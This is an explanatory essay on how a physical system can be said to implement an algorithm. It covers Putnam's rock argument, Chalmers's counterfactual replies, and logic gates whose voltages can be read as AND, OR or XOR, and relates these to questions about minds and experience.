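# Which Algorithm Is a Physical System Running? Ambiguous Implementation and the Attribution of Agency and Experience

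## What does it mean for a physical system to run an algorithm?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as the method for adding two numbers that children learn at school. Algorithms are abstract, and mathematicians define them and prove theorems about them without mentioning any machine. Calculators, laptops and brains are physical objects, yet engineers and many cognitive scientists describe all of them as running algorithms. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and an algorithm it runs *implementation*. The same physical system can often be described as running different algorithms, and these descriptions may differ on whether the system learns, whether it has goals and, on some theories of mind, whether it feels anything.

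The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that the mathematical theory of computation covers computation in the abstract, and that a separate account of implementation has to explain what a calculator has that a rock lacks. A program can model a river or a hurricane in great detail, but that does not show that the river or hurricane is computing.

### Function, algorithm and mechanism

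The vision scientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, distinguished three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level is what the register computes and why. It computes addition, which takes (3, 4) to 7, because the conditions shoppers expect a bill to meet are the ones that define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles and paying for each leaves the total unchanged, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level is the notation the register uses for numbers and the algorithm it follows to get from the prices to the total, and the bottom level is the hardware.

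Two ways of adding 27 and 15 show why the top and middle levels need separating. Someone who counts up starts at 27, moves to the next number fifteen times and stops at 42. Someone who adds in columns adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, also reaching 42. The two procedures give the same result for every pair of whole numbers, so they compute the same function, meaning the same set of input-output pairs. But the procedures themselves have little in common. Adding 1,500 by counting takes a hundred times as many steps as adding 15, while column addition goes from two columns to four. They also lead to different mistakes, since missing a count gives 41 and forgetting the carry gives 32.

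Marr used differences of this kind as evidence. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms by which the brain might match the images from the left and right eyes. Both were based on the same theory of what the brain was computing. Experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain did not use the first algorithm, and the results favoured something close to the second.

The notation also limits which algorithms can be used. Column addition needs a place-value system, which Roman numerals lack, while counting up works even with tally marks.

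The same algorithm, in turn, can run on different hardware. A child adding with a pencil may carry digits in the same way as a register full of transistors. Marr also mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, which runs a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe. He concluded that the three levels constrain one another only loosely. In his examples, the function does not determine the algorithm, and the algorithm does not determine the mechanism. Whether a complete description of the mechanism determines the algorithm depends on what implementation is, so we need a definition of implementation that is precise enough to test.

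### Automata and the mapping account

Most of the debate uses a simple model of a machine, the finite-state automaton. It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of inputs I, and a transition rule δ that gives the next state for every combination of present state and input (δ: S × I → S). Many versions add a rule for outputs. A lamp with a push-button is an automaton with two states, *off* and *on*. Pressing the button switches it to the other state, and not pressing leaves it in the same state. An automaton can also have no inputs, in which case each state has exactly one successor and the starting state determines the whole sequence of states.

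Hilary Putnam, the philosopher behind much of this subject, proposed in the 1960s what the literature now calls the *simple mapping account* of implementation. It has two conditions:

- there is a mapping *m* from the physical states of the system to the states of the automaton;
- the physical transitions mirror the abstract ones. If the automaton goes from s₁ to s₂, then whenever the system is in a physical state that *m* sends to s₁, it goes next into a physical state that *m* sends to s₂.

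For an automaton without inputs, the second condition is that if the physical state p leads to p′, then m(p′) = δ(m(p)). Letting the physics take a step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then applying the rule.

Physics usually describes an object as having a continuum of states, but the automaton has only a few, so the mapping has to send many physical states to each abstract state. In the lamp, every position of the switch on one side of its pivot counts as the same state, however warm the casing is. A *reading* of the system consists of a *grouping*, which determines which physical states count as the same, and a *labelling*, which determines which symbol each group stands for.

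The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry uses the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. The middle column of the table gives the encyclopedia's interpretation of the rock, and the column beside it gives a different one.

| Temperature | Alternating reading | Latching reading |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 |
| T+1 | 1 | 1 |
| T+2 | 0 | 1 |
| T+3 | 1 | 1 |

The alternating reading groups T with T+2 and T+1 with T+3. The rock then passes through 0, 1, 0, 1, as an automaton with the rule "0 leads to 1, and 1 leads to 0" would. The latching reading puts T in one group and the other three temperatures in another, so the sequence is 0, 1, 1, 1, which fits the rule "0 leads to 1, and 1 leads to 1". Each reading meets both conditions, so over the same morning the rock implements both an automaton that switches back and forth and one that switches once and then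 stays in state 1.

Some groupings fail even this lenient test. If T and T+1 count as 0, and T+2 and T+3 as 1, then 0 is followed once by 0 and once by 1, which no input-free automaton's rule allows. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 leaves the rule unchanged in the alternating reading, but in the latching reading it produces a new rule, under which the device drops to 0 and stays there.

Few people will want to say that the rock computes anything. The sun causes the changes that the mapping attributes to the rock, since at the same temperature in the evening the rock would cool. Many philosophers therefore also require that the transitions hold in circumstances that did not arise, or that each state cause the next. The rock meets neither requirement. Putnam himself later argued that on the lenient account nearly every object implements every finite automaton. Philosophers proposed the stricter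 requirements in reply to that argument, but even an ordinary electronic logic gate that meets them can be interpreted in more than one way.

### One algorithm in many systems, many algorithms in one

Philosophers of mind first became interested in implementation because of the opposite case, in which many physical systems share one algorithm or mental state. In the 1950s and 1960s, identity theorists held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Putnam objected in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain despite having very different nervous systems, and that a silicon robot or a Martian full of green slime might feel it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument in two premises. The first is that distinct physical kinds can realize some mental kinds. The second is that a mental kind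 that distinct physical kinds can realize is not identical to any one of them. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any single physical kind. The argument is valid, so critics have had to attack its premises.

The first premise, the thesis of *multiple realizability*, also served as an argument for functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. On this view, pain is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to crying out, a wish for relief and the belief that one is in pain, regardless of what that state is made of. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1972 that mousetraps and valve lifters are also defined by what they do. Software offered an even better model, since the same program can run on different hardware.

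Researchers disagree about how often multiple realization occurs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment that rerouted ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, so two kinds of tissue seemed to support the same mental capacity. Sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that the rerouted tissue had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. In *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, Miłkowski doubts that defenders of computational theories of mind need the multiple realization thesis, and suggests they appeal instead to the fact that computation is substrate-neutral. Putnam eventually used the thesis to argue against functionalism, on the grounds that two systems might share a mental state without sharing a computational one.

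The converse relation, in which a single system realizes several algorithms, is a separate matter. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, call it "multiple specifiability" and describe it as a kind of inversion of multiple realizability. They define a system as multiply specifiable if two ways of assigning the same labels to its physical inputs and outputs produce functions that disagree for at least one input.

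In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir take an adding machine and relabel every value x as 2ˣ. What was 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32, and every other sum likewise becomes a product, because 2ˣ × 2ʸ = 2ˣ⁺ʸ. The machine now multiplies, although nothing inside it has changed. Slide rules work on the same principle. The user adds two lengths by laying them end to end, then reads a product off a logarithmic scale. Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue that this ambiguity of labelling differs from ambiguity of grouping, which the two readings of the rock illustrate.

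Some ways of running several algorithms pose no problem. A laptop can play music and check for mail, using different parts of its memory for each. A system that implements a complicated automaton will usually implement simpler ones too. The philosopher Oron Shagrir grants this in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, but he is concerned with cases where the same parts implement two different automata of equal complexity, over the same period and through the same physical quantities.

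Such a case is a problem for *computational functionalism*, the view that running the right computation is sufficient for having a mind or an experience. *Experience* here means phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste chocolate. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that "the right computation" might mean the right function or the right algorithm. Counting up and adding in columns compute the same function, so the difference between them could matter to a mind only if the algorithm counts. The adder that doubles as a multiplier is a problem in both cases, because even its function differs between the two readings.

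Shagrir raises this problem for David Chalmers, who holds that the right kind of computational structure suffices for a mind. If one brain-like device implemented two automata that were each sufficient for a mind, it would have two minds, and neither would have to be aware of the other. Chalmers accepts that one physical object may have more than one mind and is not much troubled by this, but Shagrir thinks it makes the sufficiency claim less plausible. Shagrir admits that his argument is conditional. Nobody knows which automata would suffice for a mind, so he cannot prove that a device could implement two of them at once.

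Descriptions of behaviour raise a similar difficulty. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for every history of inputs and actions. In a thin sense, an *agent* is anything that takes in inputs and returns actions, and so anything with a policy. In a fuller sense, an agent also pursues goals. A policy belongs at Marr's top level because it specifies what the system does after each history but not how the system arrives at it. A machine that learns from its past could have the same policy as one that looks up each response in an enormous fixed table. If a single mechanism fitted both descriptions, it would be unclear what we were asking when we asked whether it learns.

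### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A sealed box takes in two numbers and displays their sum. An observer who sees only the sums cannot tell whether the box counts up or adds in columns. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which there may well be a fact about which algorithm is running, but the evidence so far is not enough to identify it. The observer could learn more by timing the box on 27 + 15 and on 27 + 1,500, or by opening it.

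Suppose the observer has opened the box and knows every voltage in it. Further measurement inside the box will not show whether it is an adder or a multiplier, because both labellings fit everything there is to measure. One response is *indeterminacy*, the view that no single fact settles the matter. Fresco and colleagues take this view of devices that are multiply specifiable. The other is *simultaneous implementation*, the view that there is a definite fact about what the box is doing, which is that it both adds and multiplies.

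Functionalists about minds should care which of these responses is right. If a device definitely implements two automata that each suffice for a mind, functionalism implies that it has two minds. If it is indeterminate which of two automata the device implements, and only one of them would suffice for a mind, it may be indeterminate whether the device has a mind.

The choice depends largely on what one requires of implementation. If a suitable mapping is enough, both mappings exist and the box implements both functions. Indeterminacy is a threat when one expects a single answer and nothing determines which it is. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that Shagrir uses different words for the two ideas. In his terms, a system may *implement* many structures, but it typically *computes* only one of the functions, and what its states represent determines which. André Curtis-Trudel holds that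 the computation is determinate once someone has fixed a labelling. According to Bowker's (2022) summary in *Introducing new work on indeterminacy and underdetermination*, this view turns the puzzle into the familiar one of choosing among several correct descriptions of the same thing.

Philosophers do not use these words consistently. Papayannopoulos and colleagues list "simultaneous implementation" and "underdetermination of computation" among the names given to one phenomenon, and Bowker declines to define indeterminacy and underdetermination because how they are related is an open question. In an abstract on the website of Ben-Gurion University's *Epistemology & Cognition Lab*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods scientists use to choose between rival physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description of a cognitive system. That may be all a neuroscientist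 needs. But a functionalist who wants to know how many minds are present has to know whether the other descriptions are false, and a good reason to prefer one description when explaining behaviour does not show that they are.

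## Does every physical system run every algorithm?

In 1988 Putnam published what he presented as a theorem: every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A system is open if its surroundings can affect it, as sunlight affects a rock, so the theorem covers almost everything. Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that running the right automaton is enough for having a mind. If that view is correct and a rock runs every automaton, then the rock has a mind. Philosophers use the term *triviality argument* for any argument that nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation.

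### Putnam's proof

The proof is in an appendix to Putnam's *Representation and Reality*. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof's definition of implementation, which is close to the simple mapping account. The proof concerns automata without inputs and has four steps.

1. An ordinary system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason is that electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks reach every such system and keep changing it.
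2. Choose a period, such as 12:00 to 12:07, and cut it into seven one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, s₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Because no state recurs, these sets do not overlap.
3. Choose an automaton and write down the sequence of states it goes through. Putnam's example has the rule "A leads to B, and B leads to A", so over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
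4. Define physical states to fit that sequence. The rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Then map a to A and b to B.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of total states | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Defined physical state | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
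| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Throughout the seven minutes, a leads to b and b leads to a, as the rule requires. The same method works for any sequence in place of ABABABA. For an automaton that goes through CDDDDDD, one would map s₁ to C and the other six sets to D. The warming rock that implemented two automata in one morning was an example of this method, with four temperatures instead of seven sets.

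John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 without a proof. He claimed that the molecules in his wall could count as running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because somewhere in their movement there is a pattern with the same structure as the program. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, remarks that one could reasonably ask Searle to show that the pattern exists. Putnam's construction does this for automata without inputs, since it gives a method for finding such a pattern in any rock or wall.

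One objection is that a and b are only lists of unrelated conditions joined by "or", not real states of the rock. Chalmers does not rely on this objection because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line would have to be objective too. Sprevak points out that uncontroversial physical states are also disjunctions. A rock can have the same net electric charge in many different microscopic arrangements, and a computer can realize one computational state through signals in different components.

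### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers argues that Putnam's argument goes wrong in its treatment of the transitions. During those seven minutes, the rock did go from a to b whenever it was in a. But a system that implements the automaton must be one that *would* go from a to b however it came to be in a. Chalmers calls this kind of conditional a *strong conditional*, and Putnam's rock fails to satisfy it in two ways.

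The rock's next state depends on what acts on it in the meantime. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam argued that an all-knowing mathematician could deduce the later state from the earlier one, but the mathematician also needs to know what will act on the rock during the following minute. Chalmers objects that the mathematician may not use this information, because the earlier state itself is supposed to bring about the later one.

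Putnam's mapping also fails to account for states that the run never reaches. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, with the rules "C leads to D" and "D leads to A". Starting from A, it will never visit either, and the mapping assigns no physical state to them. The rock reproduces a single run of the automaton, but the automaton's rules also cover runs that start from other states. Chalmers notes that a videotape of someone's life goes through a sequence of states too, but he thinks a cognitive system must be able to go through different sequences, which the videotape cannot do. Tim Maudlin and Mark Bishop have questioned whether transitions that never happen could matter to experience.

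Chalmers makes these two objections but then shows that a system can easily meet both. It needs a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part with many possible states that stays in whichever one it is put in. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial. The table shows how such a system implements the four-state automaton just described.

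| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

On the actual run, the dial is at 1 and the system alternates between A and B. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have started in C, then moved to D and then A. A larger automaton may need more dial positions, but the method is the same. The transitions are reliable because the clock is reliable, and every state of the automaton has a physical counterpart. The last position of a finite clock has no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock with infinitely many states. He thinks that most continuous systems probably contain one. Sprevak adds that one could put a wristwatch inside a system that lacks a clock.

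So Chalmers accepts a slightly weaker form of Putnam's conclusion for automata without inputs, but he denies that it is relevant to minds. The whole structure of such an automaton consists of chains of states that end in loops, and he thinks no one should have expected a structure that simple to describe a mind.

### Inputs, and a machine that records them

An automaton with inputs can branch, because its next state depends on the input as well as the current state. Putnam did not claim that a rock implements every automaton with inputs and outputs, since a rock may not take in or give out the right things. Sprevak adds that this limit holds only if we fix the physical type of the inputs and outputs, for example as keystrokes and printed text. If we may map them arbitrarily too, the rock's outer boundary can serve as both, and we can repeat Putnam's argument there.

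Putnam made the narrower claim that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements *every* one of these automata with that input-output behaviour. If he is right, a system that adds by counting up also implements adding in columns, so long as the answers match. Chalmers gives a more extreme example. One machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives. Another exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. On Putnam's view, anything that implements the first machine also implements the second. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one is disposed to behave.

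The construction again covers only the inputs that the system happened to receive. Chalmers repairs it, this time by adding a dial and an *input memory*, a part that ends up in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Suppose the simple machine has a tape that records whatever it receives. After the inputs 7 and 12, the tape holds "7, 12", which no other history would have produced. We can then work out which state the prime tester would be in after 7 and 12, map the tape's state to that one, and do the same for every other sequence. If the next input is 5, the tape will hold "7, 12, 5", and the mapping already pairs that with the state the prime tester would enter next. Every strong conditional holds, including those for inputs that never arrive, although nothing in the machine tests whether a number is prime.

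Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but accepts it. Two people who behave alike would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket. He concludes that ordinary finite automata, even with inputs, are the wrong kind of structure for a theory of mind.

### Automata with separate parts

In an ordinary finite automaton, a state is a single label with no internal structure. Computers and brains have many parts that affect one another, so Chalmers introduces *combinatorial-state automata*, in which a state is a vector [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component can take several values, and the transition rule determines each component's next value from the whole previous vector and the input.

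To implement such an automaton, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the state of that region alone must determine the component's value. The system's transitions must also match the automaton's rules for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

A small example shows how much harder this is to satisfy. Take an automaton with two components, each 0 or 1, that swap values at every step, so that [0, 1] becomes [1, 0]. Two clocks that don't influence each other cannot implement it. Suppose the left clock is at three and will move to four. To implement the swap, four would have to stand for 0 when the right clock's current state stands for 0, and for 1 when it stands for 1. But four can stand for only one value. No grouping or labelling of the clocks' states helps, because the left clock does not respond to the right one.

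Chalmers then looks for a loophole. Giving each part an input memory fails for the same reason that the clocks do. But if every part recorded the complete previous state of all the parts, each combination would leave a unique trace, and one could map the traces to whatever the automaton requires. With three parts, each record becomes at least three times longer at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. An automaton complex enough to be a candidate for a mind would need far more than three parts, so the records would grow even faster.

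Chalmers concludes that no physically realistic system implements a complex combinatorial-state automaton by accident. Searle's wall almost certainly does not run WordStar, because its parts do not affect one another in the ways the program requires. Chalmers is still uneasy that the impossibly large machines satisfy his definition, since he thinks they should not. He considers also requiring that a uniform causal mechanism underlie each formal transition, but he does not work this out.

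### Does the stricter definition hold?

Sprevak argues that the vector notation contributes nothing by itself. One can encode each vector as a single number by using its entries as exponents of successive primes, so that [2, 1, 3] becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1,500. Different vectors give different numbers. The combinatorial automaton is then an ordinary finite automaton written in another way, and the earlier constructions apply to it. Only the requirement that separate parts realize the components can block those constructions, and whether it does depends on what "separate" means.

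Chalmers takes it to mean occupying different regions of space. Sprevak replies that genuine computers don't have to work this way. Signals at different frequencies can share the same space, as radio broadcasts do, and early computers stored data as successive pulses travelling through one tube of mercury. Chalmers had also mentioned virtual memory, in which data can move between physical locations during a computation.

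Sprevak also argues that requiring spatially separate parts is not enough to rule out trivial implementations. Any region of a rock is an open system, so by Putnam's theorem it implements any automaton one likes. If whatever happens at the borders between several neighbouring regions is treated as inputs and outputs, again under any mapping one likes, the regions together go through the required sequence of vectors. This matches a single run. Sprevak says the match is not hard to extend to transitions that did not occur, but he does not show how, and that is the difficult part. Each region would have to respond differently to every relevant combination of states in its neighbours, which is what made Chalmers's recording machine grow so fast. Sprevak's objection therefore weakens Chalmers's definition of separate parts more than it weakens his claim that rocks do not implement complex automata.

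According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), under minimal conditions every neural network implements every algorithm if nothing restricts the translation between the two. These implementations even correctly predict the effects of intervening on the network. But an unrestricted translation can ignore the boundaries between the network's units, so the result does not refute a condition that requires separate parts. It does show that counterfactuals cannot rule out arbitrary readings unless the translation is also restricted.

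Chalmers's definition may also fail to cover the algorithms that cognitive scientists care about. He says that one can redescribe any other kind of computing machine as a combinatorial-state automaton. Sprevak answers that the redescription loses distinctions that matter. A Turing machine, for example, has a head that controls the process and a tape that holds the data, and it can reach a distant square only by passing the squares in between. The automaton's state vector treats the head and tape as components like any others, so the redescription may preserve the function the machine computes but lose the algorithm it uses.

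Sprevak wants an account of implementation that is clear, blocks the triviality arguments and does not define computation in terms of anyone's beliefs or interests. He thinks any two of these are fairly easy to achieve together, but that no one has yet achieved all three.

### Accepting the theorem

Unlike Chalmers, Schweizer (2019) keeps the simple mapping account in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*. He agrees that a bucket of water implements whatever automaton cognitive science might one day attribute to the brain. But concluding that the bucket has a mind also requires the premise that implementing the automaton is sufficient for having a mind, and Schweizer gives up that premise. Most defenders of computational theories of mind instead try to show that the bucket does not really implement the automaton.

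He finds nothing like that premise in other sciences. Geologists have no simple sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain. He thinks being a cognitive system is a matter of degree and depends on many capacities, such as using language and planning.

Computation can still explain those capacities. A useful computational description of the brain would start from real stimuli and behaviour, follow the causal pathways that neuroscientists find, and predict both the next brain state and the next utterance. The bucket has no conversational behaviour to explain. Schweizer points out that Putnam's theorem does not undermine electrical engineering either, because engineers choose the mappings that let them predict and control their devices.

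This is a good defence of computational psychology, but it doesn't help computational functionalists, because the premise Schweizer drops is their central claim. His argument is also about cognitive capacities, and it is less obvious that whether a system feels pain could be a matter of degree and scientific convenience.

### Where the computing happens

Another reply comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. To get a move from it, someone would have to translate the board position into a state of the water, and translate a later state into a move. If the translation takes as much computation as choosing a move without the waterfall, the waterfall has contributed nothing to choosing the move.

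In the forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, Manheim (2024) applies the same idea to Putnam's rock. He argues that by Putnam's method, one could say the whole numbers implement any computation, by pairing 1 with its first step, 2 with its second and so on. To fill in the list, someone has to run the computation elsewhere. The same is true of the ABABABA proof, because we cannot decide whether s₅ should count as a or b until we know which state the automaton is in at its fifth step, and we cannot learn that from the rock. With a real calculator, by contrast, a short, fixed rule for reading the display gives answers that the user did not already have.

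Manheim adds that a general method for building such mappings would have to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. But Putnam's theorem is about finite automata over a fixed period, and anyone can work out their sequence of states step by step, so this part of the reply doesn't apply to the theorem.

The main part explains why nobody can use a rock as a computer, but it may not show that the rock does not implement the automaton. A commenter on the post objected that a mapping does not have to be written down to exist. Nobody has written down a mapping for the brain either, and functionalists do not think that brains need a written mapping to think. Manheim replied that the brain's circuits visibly do complex work and the rock's states do not, but conceded that "refuting" might be too strong a word.

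The commenter is right that the mapping exists. In mathematics, a mapping is a set of pairs, and the pairs in Putnam's table exist whether or not anyone calculates them. To exclude the rock, the definition of implementation must also require the mapping to be simple compared with the computation. That is reasonable, but it needs a measure of simplicity and a cut-off, and a functionalist would have to explain why the presence of a mind should depend on them.

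*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) gives a related answer to Putnam. It defines a system's intelligence density as log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs and C is the length of its full description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not shorten the description of the other. Choi argues that relabelling a wall's states does not create independent outputs, because the state at one moment determines the state at the next. The wall's density is therefore about zero, however many automata one reads into it.

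But determinism cannot distinguish the wall from a working computer. Each state of the computer also determines the next, and Choi himself proves that successive outputs of a repeated procedure are easy to predict from one another. A multiplier differs from the wall because its answer to one problem is generally little help in predicting its answer to an unrelated one, while the wall has no comparable range of responses to different inputs. This is close to Chalmers's point about sensitivity to inputs, with a numerical measure added. It concerns how intelligent a system is, so someone could accept it and still hold that the wall implements WordStar with an intelligence density of zero.

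### From every algorithm to more than one

Putnam's unrestricted result thus depends on a lax definition of implementation. The definition must allow any grouping of physical states, and either the transitions need to hold only on the actual run or the automata must be so simple that a clock and a dial can implement them. If a definition requires separate parts that respond correctly to one another in every combination of their states, there is no good argument that a rock runs a word processor.

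But a rule that excludes most readings may still allow several. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, sketch a proof that many physical systems can count as performing infinitely many computations. Their proof uses systems that can run any program, with the program and its data both encoded in the starting state. If the program is fixed and only the data vary, the system computes whatever that program computes. This kind of ambiguity is fairly harmless, since different programs use different starting states, as they do on a laptop. However, Wolpert and Korbel add that even systems without this ability usually fit many computations, and they ask how to identify one of them as the computation the system performs. For systems that nobody designed, such as brains and insect colonies, there is no engineer's plan that could help answer this question.

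Chalmers accepts that one system can implement more than one automaton. He says that every system implements a trivial one-state automaton, most implement a two-state automaton, and a brain probably implements many automata. He suggests that if minds arise from implementing automata, we should attribute a mind to a system paired with an automaton. Schweizer also sees no reason to think that the demands of explanation would leave only one computational description of the brain. Many of these descriptions may be compatible, but Chalmers's conditions do not obviously rule out Shagrir's harder case, in which the same parts implement two equally complex automata.

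## Can one device run two algorithms under strict rules?

Electronic logic gates meet the conditions that exclude Putnam's rock. They would respond reliably to every combination of inputs, even those nobody applies, and we can check all the combinations because there are so few. An ordinary gate has two input terminals and one output terminal, and engineers treat the voltage at each terminal as either 1 (true) or 0 (false). The gate computes a *Boolean function*, which gives a 1 or a 0 for each of the four possible pairs of inputs. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one of them is.

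### Changing the labels

Fresco and colleagues describe a gate whose terminals are always either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
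| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. Each labelling gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs, so neither relies on ignoring cases that didn't arise. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

Swapping every 0 and 1 in a Boolean function's table gives its *dual*. AND and OR are duals, as are XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and XNOR, which gives 1 when the inputs are equal. Fresco and colleagues conclude that a system's physical dynamics do not, in general, determine which function it computes. The physical description is a hypothesis about how the system behaves, so a scientist cannot choose it freely, but even the correct description is consistent with both a function and its dual.

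The exceptions are *self-dual* functions, which stay the same when 0 and 1 change places. The simplest interesting one is NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. An inverter turns high into low and low into high, so it computes NOT whichever of the two is labelled 1. Any circuit built only from self-dual components also computes a self-dual function, so wiring inverters together never creates this ambiguity.

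A circuit can be self-dual even when its parts are not, as in majority voting. Suppose a circuit with three inputs sends each pair through a gate like the one in the table, then combines the three results with a component whose output is high if any of its inputs is high. If high means yes, the circuit tests whether some pair of voters both said yes. If low means yes, it tests whether every pair contains at least one yes. Both tests succeed exactly when at least two of the three voters said yes, so the labels make no difference to the function. But the two procedures have AND and OR in opposite places, so the algorithm is still ambiguous even though the function is settled.

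So far, each voltage has had the same label wherever it occurs. If we are allowed to label the three terminals separately, there are 2³ = 8 labellings, and for the gate in the table each gives a different function, out of the 16 possible for two inputs. Relabelling an input only rearranges the rows, and relabelling the output swaps the 0s and 1s in the output column. Since AND outputs a single 1, relabelling can produce a table with a single 1 or a single 0 in any of the four rows.

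An XOR gate yields only two functions. Changing the label at any terminal turns XOR into XNOR, and changing it at another terminal turns it back into XOR. The six remaining functions ignore at least one of their inputs. Circuit designers call functions related by relabeling *NPN-equivalent*. *Classifying Functions with Exact Synthesis* applies the term to two functions if one can be turned into the other by negating inputs, negating the output or swapping inputs. According to Complex Projective 4-Space's *4-input 2-output Boolean circuits* (2020), every two-input gate that uses both inputs is equivalent to either AND or XOR if inverters are not counted.

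Labelling the terminals separately follows engineering practice, though it may look like cheating because changing one label has the same effect as adding an inverter that isn't there. Engineers routinely let a low voltage mean true on some wires and false on others. They only have to make sure that a wire between two gates has the same label at both ends.

### Changing the groups

Relabelling keeps the same two groups of voltages, but in an example from Shagrir the groups themselves change. His gate, P, has three levels: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (above 5 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. High always means 1 and low always means 0, so the only choice is whether middle counts as 0 or 1.

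| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Middle counts as high (1) | Middle counts as low (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low | middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| middle | low | middle | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle | middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle | high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
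| high | middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Counting the middle as high gives OR in all nine rows, and counting it as low gives AND in all nine. Grouping high with low and leaving the middle on its own fails, because two low inputs give a low output, while a low and a high input give a middle one. Under that grouping, the same pair of input values would lead to two different results.

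Because AND and OR are duals, P might be only a version of the two-level gate. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a gate for which this can't be true. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. It computes XOR if the middle counts as low and OR if the middle counts as high. XOR and OR are not duals, so swapping 0 and 1 cannot turn one into the other. Labelling each terminal separately can't do so either, because XOR has two 1s in its table, OR has three, and no relabelling turns an even number of 1s into an odd number.

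Papayannopoulos and colleagues call ambiguity of grouping *functional indeterminacy* and ambiguity of labelling *interpretative indeterminacy*. Fresco and colleagues' definition of a multiply specifiable system covers both, and they leave open whether the two ambiguities differ in kind.

The difference between relabelling and regrouping matters if one thinks that a computation is a pattern of causes and effects, because relabelling does not change the pattern. In the two-level gate, the AND and OR readings have the same states and transitions under different names. Some philosophers, including Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, conclude that the choice between these readings is not a question about computation. That argument does not apply to regrouping, because XOR and OR are different patterns whatever one calls their states.

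### From gates to whole automata

A single gate could not plausibly be a mind, so Shagrir uses gates of this kind as building blocks. He adds another three-level gate, S, which outputs the lower of its two input levels. S is an AND gate whether the middle level counts as high or low.

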